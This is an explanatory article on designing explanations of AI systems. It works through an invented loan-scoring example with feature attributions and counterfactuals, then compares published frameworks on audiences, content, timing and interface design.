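# Frameworks for designing explanations of AI systems across different contexts

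## What does it mean to design an explanation of an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for making AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. Most of these methods are algorithms. A programmer runs one on a trained model, often to explain its output for a single case, and gets back a list of weights, a highlighted region of an image, a rule or a few similar cases. Explanation design is the broader work of deciding who an explanation is for, what it covers, what form it takes and when to give it, and then testing the result. The right decisions depend on the context, which covers the audience, task, stakes, available time, legal duties and setting in which people will use the explanation. For example, a doctor with two minutes per patient and an engineer looking for a bug may need very different explanations of the same model.

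Running an explanation method is only a small part of designing an explanation of an AI system. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems that remain once a product team has a toolbox of methods. The team has to select a suitable method from a large and growing number, then translate its output into something a particular person can use in the middle of their work. Translation is hard partly because researchers built many of the methods for machine-learning engineers inspecting their own models. A nurse or a borrower lacks an engineer's training and wants an explanation for different reasons.

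Practitioners run into both problems. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight had not known which method to choose, and 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Eighteen gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice of method, while only ten cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small and probably leans towards enthusiasts: about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Still, guidance does seem to lag behind supply. Among 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users. (A language model did the counting; it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample they checked by hand.)

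### One refusal, explained several ways

A small invented case shows what there is to select and translate. A lender scores every applicant with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 8:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of dollars) − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years in current job

One applicant earns $40,000, has missed two payments and has held the same job for three years. The score is 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, and the lender refuses the loan.

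The formula is a global explanation because it describes the system's behaviour in general. Anyone can see from it that a missed payment subtracts three points, as many as $15,000 of income adds. An account of why this applicant scored 5 is a local explanation because it concerns one output. Both are easy to produce here because the lender's model is readable by design, meaning that a person can follow its logic without help. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

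Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a model that builds several hundred decision trees and combines their votes. Nobody can read that many trees, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a model that is not itself readable. One option is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the first. The old formula could serve as a surrogate if it gave similar answers to the trees. The concern would then be faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. Suppose the trees reject everyone with two missed payments, whatever their income. A formula that agrees with the trees about most people would still mislead this applicant into thinking that a raise could help.

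*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using readable models from the start. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that readable models are preferable where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a readable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools.

Feature attribution is the most popular family of post-hoc methods. It gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output, usually by comparison with some reference case. Here the reference is the average applicant:

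| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference × weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 × 2 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 × −3 | −4.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 4 | −1 × 1 | −1 |
| Score | 5 | 11.5 | | −6.5 |

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, gives exactly these values for a linear formula whose inputs vary independently. The attributions add up to the difference between this score and the average score. In a linear formula, the order in which the inputs are changed from the average applicant's values to the real applicant's doesn't affect the attributions. When a model's inputs interact, the order does matter, so SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders. LIME, the other common method, builds a surrogate model that covers only cases similar to the one being explained. It runs the original model on many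 altered versions of the case and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

The choice of reference case is easy to overlook, but it can change the main reason an explanation gives. If the applicant is compared with people who have the same payment record and time in their job but earn $60,000, those people score 12 − 6 + 3 = 9 and get the loan. The attributions are now −4 for income and zero for everything else, so the main reason for the refusal changes from missed payments to income, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows the same effect with loan data. When the comparison moves from the average applicant to similar applicants, the size of the loan drops out of the reasons and annual income becomes the primary one. Both sets of attributions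 are faithful, so someone has to decide which comparison the reader has in mind.

Two other forms of explanation don't use weights. An example-based explanation shows comparable cases, such as past applicants with a similar profile and what happened to their loans. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who earned £30,000 and did not get a loan, but would have got it with £45,000. In the paper's definition, all other variables stay constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible. The applicant in the invented case has three simple counterfactuals. The score would have been 8 with one fewer missed payment, an income of $55,000, or three more years in the job.

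### Four people, one set of facts

The developer who maintains the formula cares less about a single refusal than about whether −3 is the right weight, that is, whether a missed payment predicts default strongly enough to cancel $15,000 of income. The −4.5 mainly helps the developer decide what to investigate. If missed payments are the largest factor in many refusals, it is worth checking how that field gets filled in, because a clerical error there takes three points off an applicant's score.

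A loan officer reviewing this application must decide whether to follow the system's recommendation. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Attributions direct the officer to the missed payments, which may have an explanation the formula cannot take into account, such as a single hospital stay during which two payments were missed. In the loan scenario in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), an officer instead checks the recommendation for a customer by looking at similar customers who received the same decision. An online demonstration described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which presents a toolkit from IBM, also shows how well those similar customers went on to repay.

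An auditor needs the whole formula and the outcomes of many applicants. In this one refusal, years in job looks like a minor item at −1, but it lowers the score of nearly every 22-year-old who applies to the lender. That pattern would not be obvious from reading individual explanations one at a time, however many there were.

Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation should help the applicant understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time. The attributions help with the first aim. They give the applicant a mental model, which is a person's own picture of how a system works, accurate or not. Here the applicant would conclude, roughly correctly, that the missed payments counted most against them. Comparisons with other people are useful to the officer but much less useful to the applicant. *Generating User-friendly Explanations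 for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of an explanation that reports only that the applicant's credit score resembled another person's. That might help an AI engineer but is of little or no use to the applicant.

Knowing a user's role is not enough to choose an explanation method either, because one person's needs change during the day. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, participants preferred SHAP bar charts as the default because they could understand them under time pressure. They also valued counterfactuals but found them too complex and slow for routine use, so they wanted them one click away for questionable or high-stakes predictions.

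### A true answer with nothing to do

Of the three counterfactuals, "one missed payment fewer" is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is useless as advice because the payments are in the past. Research on recourse, the steps a person could take to get a better decision, distinguishes inputs by whether the person can change them. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) treats income in a public credit dataset as actionable. It treats counts of late payments as inputs that may change, but not through the applicant's direct action. *ElliCE* (2026) is stricter and lists historical records, along with demographic attributes, among the inputs that a search for recourse must hold fixed.

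Without such a constraint, a search for the smallest change ranks first the one counterfactual that no applicant can carry out. In the formula's units, the three counterfactuals require changes of 1 (a payment), 1.5 (tens of thousands of dollars) and 3 (years). The first is still useful if the lender has recorded a missed payment by mistake, because the applicant can learn from it that correcting the record would reverse the decision. It therefore serves the aim of contesting the decision but not the aim of changing the outcome, and the arithmetic doesn't distinguish between these aims.

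The income counterfactual looks better, but it also depends on assumptions the applicant cannot see. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) stresses that a change in an input is not itself an action, and that one action can change several inputs at once. Suppose the applicant reaches $55,000 by changing employer. Years in the job fall to zero, and the score is 11 − 6 + 0 = 5, the same as before. A raise to $55,000 from the current employer would have worked, but a new job would need to pay $70,000. Even then, the advice is good only if the lender still uses the same model when the applicant reapplies, an assumption that *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) spells out.

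Which change is easiest depends on the person. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* asks for the action that is easiest by the applicant's own measure, which the lender generally does not know. *FOCUS* (2019), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, concludes that the affected individual, not the developer, should decide what counts as actionable, and recommends treating counterfactuals as a menu of options. That seems right, though someone still has to remove the options that nobody could act on.

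These failures are common in realistic lending data. American lenders must give refused applicants reasons, and *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders often take them from the top of a SHAP or LIME list. The paper tests this practice on three public credit datasets. For each refusal, it lists up to four inputs and checks whether changing any one of them alone, within feasible limits, would have led to approval. With a simple statistical model (logistic regression) on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such input, a result the paper calls "reasons without recourse".

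The failures are partly due to the model. Only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have reached approval by changing a single input, 36.8% needed to change two or more together, and for 22.2% no feasible change would have helped. Even a perfect list of single inputs would have helped fewer than half of them. But SHAP fell well short of that limit, and removing the unchangeable inputs from its lists raised the share with at least one useful entry only from 22.7% to 29.7%. Results on the other datasets varied considerably, and on one of them SHAP's failure rate was 46.8%.

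As a remedy, Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to that input alone that would lead to approval. In the invented case, missed payments would score zero, so the letter would omit them. A list of inputs can still mislead when it omits the direction of change, because anyone who read "income" in a refusal letter would try to earn more. With a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only change in income that would have led to approval was a decrease of at least 581.

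### From expert systems to frameworks

People wanted computers to explain their conclusions before machine learning's current success. Expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could justify a conclusion by citing a rule's conditions. For example, a system could recommend a tax cut because its rule required high inflation and a trade deficit, and both were present. In work on context-aware computing, in which devices sense a user's situation and adapt to it, Bellotti and Edwards argued that systems should not act on people's behalf without giving them control. From 2016, attention moved to opaque machine-learning models. LIME appeared that year and SHAP the next, and researchers went on to produce hundreds of methods as European data-protection law and government funding added pressure. The human-centred approach began as a reaction, when researchers in human-computer interaction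 and the social sciences pointed out that the output of these methods was far from the explanations people look for. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers across 16 AI products to find out what was going wrong in practice.

Most frameworks for explanation design came out of that shift. A framework is a structured guide to designing an explanation, and dozens now exist. They fall into four kinds, which help the lender in quite different ways.

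The procedure from Liao and colleagues starts with collecting users' questions about the system, then grouping and ranking them. Designers and engineers then match the important questions to explanation methods, and the process ends with repeated rounds of design and testing. A lender following this procedure would talk to refused applicants before running an explanation method such as SHAP.

A classification can sort explanation methods or audiences. Arya and colleagues arrange methods in a small decision tree, which leads to a named method through choices such as whether to explain the data or the model, and one output or the whole model. For Bob, their refused applicant, the tree leads to a method that looks for features whose change could alter the decision. The tree is quick to use, but it presupposes that somebody already knows what Bob wants. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl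 and colleagues, 2025) divides audiences into developers, operators, validators and subjects, which fits the developer, officer, auditor and applicant above.

Principles are requirements that any good design should respect. Bellotti and Edwards's demand for user control is an early example. Principles apply across many applications because they are general, but they leave specific design choices open. For example, a lender who accepts that applicants deserve some control must still choose among three counterfactuals.

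An evaluation scheme sets out how to judge an existing explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent scheme alongside a systematic review. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, even when the model is readable by design. "One missed payment fewer" easily meets both criteria, so a scheme for the lender would also have to assess what the applicant can do with the answer.

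Many published frameworks combine different kinds of guidance. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) pairs each step of a design procedure with ways to evaluate it, so that a team can check at every stage whether it is still on course. Dhar and colleagues combine their classifications with three questions in sequence: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it.

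## Who is the explanation for, and what, how and when should they be told?

Dhar and colleagues wrote their framework for practitioners who have many explanation methods but, in the authors' view, no general procedure for choosing among them. The framework asks who the explanation is for, what it should contain and how it should be delivered. A table for each question sorts the possible answers, and the tables for what and how also list suggested audiences. The authors concentrate on post-hoc methods for models that process text, though they expect the framework to adapt to other systems. They also work through the example of a hospital model, so readers can check whether the tables lead to the authors' chosen design.

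### Three questions and their tables

The framework's four audiences differ in what they know and what they are trying to do:

| Audience | Examples | Domain knowledge | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Debug and improve the model |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use outputs to support decisions |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Check fairness, robustness and compliance |
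| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust a decision |

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field in which people use the model, such as medicine. Dhar and colleagues avoid sorting people by job title because different jobs can share a goal. For example, a data scientist and a theorist may both simply want to understand the model. Validators can include advocacy groups that look for unfairness. The roles can overlap, as when a developer audits a model.

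The content of an explanation depends on the method, and the framework compares methods on four axes. Scope is the choice between local and global explanation. Focus separates behavioural methods, which relate a model's inputs to its outputs, from mechanistic methods, which examine its internal parts. Model specificity distinguishes methods that need access to the model's internals from model-agnostic methods, which need only its inputs and outputs. Operational cost is the time and computing power an explanation takes. LIME and kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, often query the model hundreds of times, and mechanistic methods may need dedicated hardware.

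| Method | Scope | Focus | Specificity | Suggested audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution | Local | Behavioural | Specific | Developers, validators |
| Surrogate methods, including SHAP and LIME | Local or global | Behavioural | Agnostic | Developers, validators |
| Counterfactuals | Local | Behavioural | Agnostic | Operators, validators, subjects |
| Probing | Global | Behavioural | Specific | Validators |
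| Circuit tracing | Global | Mechanistic | Specific | Developers |
| Sparse autoencoders | Global | Mechanistic | Specific | Developers |

Gradient-based attribution measures how much a tiny change in each input would change the output. Probing tests whether a model's internal state contains information about some property, such as a word's part of speech. Circuit tracing follows the internal connections behind a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that a person can try to name. The table omits the amount of computation each method needs because it varies so much with the model and input size.

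Dhar and colleagues classify operators and subjects the same way on all four axes. Both generally need local, behavioural explanations that take few resources to produce and don't require access to the model's internals. The axes therefore can't distinguish an explanation for a doctor from one for a patient, so most of the difference has to come from how the explanation is delivered.

An explanation can be numerical, visual, textual or interactive, and designers can combine these forms. Numbers are compact, but readers need to be comfortable with statistics to understand them, and they can make a shaky result look objective. Heatmaps and charts are quick to read but easy to overinterpret. Plain language suits non-specialists, but a fluent sentence may misdescribe the model or leave out its uncertainty. Dhar and colleagues consider this especially dangerous when the sentence justifies a decision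 such as a loan refusal. Interactive tools let people change the inputs and see how the output changes.

The advice on who should get which form of explanation is inconsistent. The table recommends interactive tools for operators and subjects, while the accompanying text calls them especially attractive to developers, validators and skilled operators. The text also recommends visual explanations for subjects, but the table does not.

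Alongside the three questions, Dhar and colleagues ask designers to consider who gets left out. Developers and validators usually have access to the model's details, while patients, applicants and defendants often receive a vague rationale. An institution may tell people just enough to make them comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it. Dhar and colleagues also want explanations to show who is responsible for a decision and how to contest it. They provide no table for these concerns, so the team decides how much weight to give them.

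### A hospital model, from clinician to bar chart

In the worked example, a hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The inputs include age, lab results, other illnesses, medications and earlier hospital stays. The explanation is for a clinician, must support an intervention, and has to be cheap because the hospital has a small budget for explanation tools.

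The clinician is an operator who has deep medical training, knows little about machine learning, and must respond quickly to a high-risk alert. Dhar and colleagues point out that choosing the clinician as the audience excludes the patient. It also treats a senior cardiologist and an overburdened resident as the same user, although they may differ in how much time they have and how much they trust automation.

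For the content, the team needs a local explanation because the alert concerns one patient. The team has full access to the model but can use only methods that need little computing. The authors conclude that a feature attribution method like SHAP fits. They accept that physicians may not understand how SHAP works and leave that problem to the delivery stage.

They suggest presenting the explanation as a ranked bar chart, because clinicians are used to structured data and need to read the explanation quickly. The largest contributions in the chart are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15). A plain-language sentence can accompany the chart. The hospital should also document the method's limits, evaluate the method, let clinicians flag confusing explanations, and log how they use the explanations.

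This design doesn't follow from the tables. The table of methods recommends surrogate methods such as SHAP for developers and validators, but only counterfactuals for operators. The cost limit also fits poorly with the authors' description of kernel SHAP as slow. Faster versions exist for particular kinds of model, and the hospital's full access would allow one, but the case does not mention them.

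SHAP enters the design through the focus axis. The options on that axis are behavioural and mechanistic methods, but the value used in the case is "feature attribution", which is already a family of methods. If the team entered "behavioural" instead, three of the six rows would remain: gradient-based attribution, surrogate methods and counterfactuals. The team would then choose counterfactuals based on the audience column. The choice of SHAP therefore depends on a judgement that is not in the tables.

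This judgement may well be good, since it matches the preferences of the cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. If they are typical, the table's audience column is its weak point. Dhar and colleagues fairly call the column's entries "indicative starting points", but a team that started there would have begun with the explanation that busy clinicians wanted kept one click away.

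The chart also does little to meet the requirement that the explanation support an intervention. Its longest bar represents an emergency admission, which, like the loan applicant's missed payments, is in the past and can't be changed. Low sodium is treatable, but its value of +0.18 means only that it raised the model's estimate, and treating it might not lower the patient's risk. Dhar and colleagues warn that clinicians may not notice that the model's reasoning is non-causal.

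A smaller problem is that the sample sentence doesn't match the chart. It attributes the high risk to the emergency visit, low sodium and several earlier readmissions. The chart's top factors include high blood pressure but not the readmissions. A clinician who saw both would not know which to believe.

A trial with a few clinicians would probably have caught the mismatch, but the case is a "thought experiment" without users, and the authors leave empirical testing to future work. The case shows that a team can work through the questions in order and that doing so raises issues the team might otherwise miss, such as the patient's exclusion, but it provides no evidence that the chart would help anyone. The tables can narrow the options, but choosing among them requires knowing what a clinician does with the answer.

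Repeating the exercise for the patient would change little before the delivery stage, because subjects need the same kind of content on all four axes. But *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) distinguishes the two readers by purpose. Clinicians typically need to inspect what each feature contributed, while patients need an accessible account that does not alarm them. Rewording a bar chart might not be enough to give patients that account.

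### Other ways to divide an audience

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) had already criticised frameworks that derive people's needs from their roles. Doctors and patients can both count as "consumers" of a model, although they need different explanations. Scales that run from novice to expert are also flawed because they ignore what people know from experience. The criticism also applies to the four audiences above, each of which has a fixed level of knowledge and a single goal. A nurse admitted with heart failure, for example, is a subject but has a lot of domain knowledge.

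Suresh and colleagues describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge may be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain (here, medicine) or the milieu (the physical and social setting). That gives nine combinations, and one person can have several. A patient who has lived with heart failure for ten years may have no formal medical knowledge but much personal knowledge of the domain.

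A system's milieu, or social setting, affects what an explanation should contain. Suresh and colleagues would consider an account of a lending model and its data incomplete if it didn't explain how the data came to be skewed, for instance through redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

Needs come at three levels. Two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, lie behind almost everything. Below them are seven objectives:

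- debugging or improving the model
- complying with rules
- deciding how to act on an output
- justifying an action to others
- knowing how one's data is used
- learning about the domain
- contesting a decision

The lowest level consists of five tasks that people can carry out directly. They can judge whether a particular prediction is reliable, detect mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, find out what information the model uses, see how different factors influence its output, and learn its strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for instance, helps a person contest a decision and helps a doctor decide whether to follow one. The typology leaves out methods such as counterfactuals because they are ways to carry out a task.

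Applied to the hospital case, this scheme identifies a need that is easy to miss when the clinician is described only as an operator. The clinician's objective is to decide how to act on an alert, and Suresh and colleagues connect that objective with judging the prediction's reliability and knowing the model's limits. They cite interviews in which doctors consistently wanted to know a tool's specific limitations. The SHAP chart supports a different task, understanding how factors influenced the output. A confidence estimate or a list of patients for whom the model performs badly might serve the clinician better, or should at least accompany the chart.

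Suresh and colleagues tested their vocabulary by using it to code 58 papers on interpretability, with at least two team members reading each paper. Every category appeared more than once, but the counts varied widely. Instrumental knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the milieu in four. Debugging and justifying actions were objectives in 21 papers each, while contesting a decision appeared in seven and knowing how one's data is used in six. The papers on contesting decisions and on data use mostly argued from law that people have these needs, without building anything to meet them.

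The coding supports the claim that the vocabulary fits published research, but it does not show whether teams that use the vocabulary design better explanations. Suresh and colleagues left one need that came up in the papers, persuading the user, out of the scheme because it comes from the company that deploys the system rather than the person who receives the explanation.

This also has a practical use in recruiting study participants. If doctors are hard to find, medical students may be acceptable substitutes because they share formal medical knowledge. Substitutes are harder to find for a study of loan explanations, since participants need experience of credit similar to that of real applicants.

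The scheme describes people better than the four audiences do, but the extra detail makes it harder to choose a method. Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 pairings, not counting combinations of several kinds of knowledge, and the scheme does not assign methods to them.

Another possible remedy is a longer list of roles, such as the six in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025): developer, designer, owner, user, regulator and society. Dhar and colleagues object to a similar "society" category in another classification because it could include everyone. A longer list also doesn't address variation within a group. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) cites work by Langer and colleagues showing that members of one group can differ in expertise, background and expectations, and that a person can belong to several groups at once.

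### Pairing goals with measures

Mohseni and colleagues sort people by expertise, but their main purpose is to connect each design goal with a way to check whether it has been met. They review 226 papers and derive eight goals for three user groups. AI novices, who use AI products in daily life, need to understand how a system works, know how far to rely on it, notice bias, and see how it uses their data. Data experts, including data scientists and specialists in fields such as medicine, need to inspect models and tune or select them. AI experts, who build the models, need to interpret and debug them.

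Hospital clinicians are hard to place in this scheme. It defines medical specialists as data experts, but tuning a model is not part of a ward doctor's work. The paper's table lists a study of a clinical decision-support system under the goals of novices. The paper describes the groups as mainly for convenience and notes that goals overlap, so the clinician's goal is probably a better guide than the group label.

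The five kinds of measure are more useful, because each checks something different:

- **Mental model:** researchers ask users to predict what the system will do or when it will fail.
- **Usefulness and satisfaction:** interviews, ratings and time spent on the task.
- **Trust and reliance:** questionnaires, and whether users follow the system's advice.
- **Human-AI task performance:** how accurately and quickly people do the job with the system's help.
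- **Computational measures:** tests of an explanation's faithfulness that need no human participants.

Mohseni and colleagues warn against using one measure for several goals. A clinician might be satisfied with a chart and still follow bad predictions.

One framework divides the work into three nested layers: the system's goals on the outside, the interface in the middle, and the algorithm that generates explanations on the inside. The team designs from the outside in, first setting goals and deciding what to explain, then choosing a format, then selecting a technique. It evaluates in the opposite order, checking the model and the faithfulness of its explanations before testing whether users understand the interface, and measuring the system's overall effects last. This order matters because an unfaithful explanation would distort every later result. For example, if clinicians made poor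 decisions with a misleading chart, a team that hadn't checked whether the explanation was faithful might blame the layout.

The paper's example is a real project in which eight university researchers spent a year on an assistant that helps ordinary newsreaders spot fake news. They made mock-ups of their three best interface sketches and tried them on a few people before choosing one. When they reviewed the model's explanations, they found mislabelled and irrelevant articles in the data, and removing them improved the model. Users reacted badly to keywords with low scores, so the team hid the weakest ones, which made the explanations clearer but somewhat less faithful to the model.

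Later the team ran large online studies to measure trust, agreement with the assistant, the accuracy of the stories people shared, and how well participants could guess the assistant's output. Testing participants' mental models in the outer layer revealed a fault in the innermost layer, where the model was usually more confident about fake news than true news because the training data was unbalanced.

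That is better evidence than a thought experiment, since the steps changed a working system. But it is a single case from the framework's authors, with no comparison team working without the framework. The authors acknowledge that it has yet to be proven useful in practice and gives little detail on each step.

### When to explain

These frameworks pay less attention to timing than to content. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) calls for fitting an explanation's timing, content, modality and format to the context of use. *XAIR* (2023), by Xu, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, sets out rules for when, what and how to explain in augmented reality, where a headset overlays digital information on the wearer's view. A badly timed explanation may cover something the wearer needs to see.

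The research began with a review of more than 100 papers and a survey of 506 people aged 18 to 54. Participants saw descriptions and pictures of five scenes in which smart glasses recommend something, such as a podcast on the drive to work or a recipe at dinner time. Of those surveyed, 89.7% wanted explanations, but 13.8% wanted them all the time and 63.4% preferred them only when the situation called for one. In interviews, 20 of the participants described needing explanations mainly when a recommendation was new or odd. For busy visual scenes such as driving, people tended to prefer audio to visual explanations, by 40%.

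Twelve experts from a technology company then revised a draft of the framework in three workshops. Each workshop included an algorithm developer, a designer, a user-experience professional and a researcher, and started from the previous workshop's version. The experts added missing factors, removed a section on where to place explanations, and asked for default options.

Two of the finished framework's eight guidelines cover timing. The system should always make an explanation available, but by default show it only when the user asks. It should show one unprompted only if the user has attention to spare and at least one of these is true: the user is surprised or confused, the output is unfamiliar, or the model is uncertain. A reminder to take an umbrella on a sunny morning meets the second condition, because the user may not know that rain is coming.

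An explanation can include seven types of content: the system's inputs and outputs, why it produced a result (or why not another), how it works in general, how certain it is, similar examples, what would happen if an input changed, and how to get a different result. Designers look up which types suit the system's goal, the user's goal and the user's knowledge of AI, and keep only those that suit all three. The default display should be short and prioritize "why", with more detail on request.

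The remaining guidelines concern form. An explanation should normally use the same channel as the recommendation, so that a spoken recommendation gets a spoken explanation, unless that channel is already busy. Visual explanations should consist mainly of text and, where possible, be part of the scene, for example as a circle around the spots on a diseased leaf.

The rule for content is explicit enough for designers to apply almost mechanically, but keeping only the explanation types that all three lists share can remove what the user most needs. In one of the paper's test cases, Michael, who knows little about AI, has started a high-protein diet and wants to be sure that a recommended recipe fits it. The lookup leaves two types of explanation, "inputs and outputs" and "why". Certainty is excluded, although Xu and colleagues say it helps people who want to check that a recommendation is reliable,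 and Michael's level of knowledge doesn't rule it out. Presumably the list for the system's goal, helping him find a recipe, doesn't include it.

The survey also supports prioritizing "why" explanations less strongly than the guideline suggests. When participants chose the types of explanation they found useful, 41.5% picked inputs and outputs, 37.1% how the system works, 31.6% "why", and 30.6% certainty. Xu and colleagues also base the priority on earlier research and the experts' advice, which may be better guides because the survey participants were judging pictures.

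Two further studies evaluated the framework. In the first, ten designers from a technology company designed explanations for two kitchen scenes, then learned the framework and revised their designs. Nine changed their designs and preferred the new version. They gave the framework an average of 74 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though six said there was a lot to learn. Since everyone used the framework on the second attempt, some of the improvement may have come from having another try.

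In the second study, the team built two of the designs into a working headset, and 12 people compared each with a version that gave recommendations without explanations. In one scene, the team had the system misidentify steak as salmon. Participants strongly preferred the versions with explanations, especially in that scene, and rated their usability at 86 and 80 out of 100.

This result supports having explanations more than it supports XAIR. The researchers did not test the designers' original versions on users, reasoning that the designers already preferred the new ones. The benefit of explaining may also be overstated. Mohseni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. They also report a proposal to use empty explanations as the baseline in studies like this.

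Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their headset did not detect the wearer's state or goals, which the timing rules depend on. They note that the framework leaves out "who" and covers mainly non-expert users, so it is not enough to determine when a clinician should see an explanation. But showing one automatically when the model is uncertain seems sensible on a hospital ward, if the clinician has time to read it.

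### Presenting the explanation

After a team decides what to explain and when, it still has to design the interface. In *Human-XAI Interaction* (2021), Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications from human-computer interaction and drew four principles from the interfaces and recommendations in them. Their review started from requirements that researchers had set for expert systems decades earlier.

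Complementary naturalness means adding plain language to a visual explanation. This helps because charts that show a model's workings accurately are often hard for non-experts to read. In one study in the review, chess players received feedback on their intended moves. Their play improved over several days when the feedback combined highlighting on the board with written reasons, but not when it used highlighting alone. The hospital's bar chart and accompanying sentence follow this principle, but the mismatch between them shows that someone must also check that the words and the picture agree.

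Responsiveness through progressive disclosure means that the interface shows a little at first and more on request. In a music recommender from the review, a "Why?" button opens a simple bar chart, and a second button opens a more detailed plot that compares several recommendations. People differ in how much they enjoy thinking through details, so a fixed amount of detail would overwhelm some and frustrate others. XAIR likewise defaults to a short explanation with an option for more.

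Flexibility through multiple ways to explain is based on the observation that people often understand something by combining several kinds of evidence. A physician, for example, seldom diagnoses from one type of data. An interface can therefore offer local and global explanations together, or feature attributions alongside counterfactuals. For the hospital, the choice between SHAP and counterfactuals would be less pressing because the clinician could have both. The team would still have to decide which to show first, and pay for two methods out of a small budget.

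Sensitivity to the mind and context means adapting the explanation to what the user believes and is doing. This is the hardest principle to apply, because the system must estimate the user's mental model. A few prototypes attempt this, including a game-playing agent that infers what its human partner has misunderstood and explains that point. A simpler solution is to let the user choose. One system for physicians has an "urgent" mode that shows only high-confidence explanations and hides most of the complexity. This kind of switch would also let the overburdened resident and the senior cardiologist use the same screen differently.

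The review covers one research community's digital library, and the first author selected the publications, so the review may have missed relevant designs from other fields. None of the 91 publications applied all four principles in one interface. Chromik and Butz find this understandable, since researchers limit what varies in an experiment to tell what caused the result. But the separate studies therefore do not show how the principles work together. Combining text, layers and alternative explanations could easily produce a screen that a clinician with two minutes per patient would ignore.

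## How can a team turn users' questions into an explanation?

Sorting people into audiences gives a team a first guess about their needs, which the team can check by asking them. One procedure is to collect people's questions about a system and then look for explanation methods that can answer them. It grew out of *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a study based on interviews with 20 designers and user-experience researchers at IBM. Their job is to find out what users need and work out with engineers what a product can offer. Most worked on tools for analysis or decision support. About two thirds of the products described their data or algorithm in general terms, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions.

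### What designers found hard

Many users wanted an explanation to help them decide what to do next. For example, one designer worked on a tool that predicts supply-chain delays. A user can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. A list of feature weights helps this user only if it shows which kind of delay it is.

The designers also had to reconcile algorithms' output with how people normally explain things. People usually signal doubt through their word choice, so one designer called a confidence score of 67% "a stupid and hard to use metric".

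Other obstacles came from the company or the users' workplace. Explaining an algorithm could expose proprietary data or raise legal concerns, and doctors didn't want anything that interrupted their work. Sometimes an explanation revealed reasoning that users considered wrong or outdated, which unnecessarily put them off the product. Designers often lacked the technical knowledge to match a user's need with a feasible method, and teams with a release date were reluctant to spend time on explanations.

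Users' needs also varied with much more than their role. Liao and colleagues identified five kinds of factor: the reason for asking, the stage of use, the type of algorithm or data, the nature of the decision, and the user's knowledge and attitudes. For example, people tended to ask about training data when they started using a system, and about a single prediction when it surprised them. With so many factors, it would be hard to list everyone's needs in advance, which is the main argument for asking each product's users.

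### From algorithms to a list of questions

The researchers brought cards with questions that users might ask, as a starting point for the interviews. They had written the questions by listing the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce, then the questions that each kind could answer.

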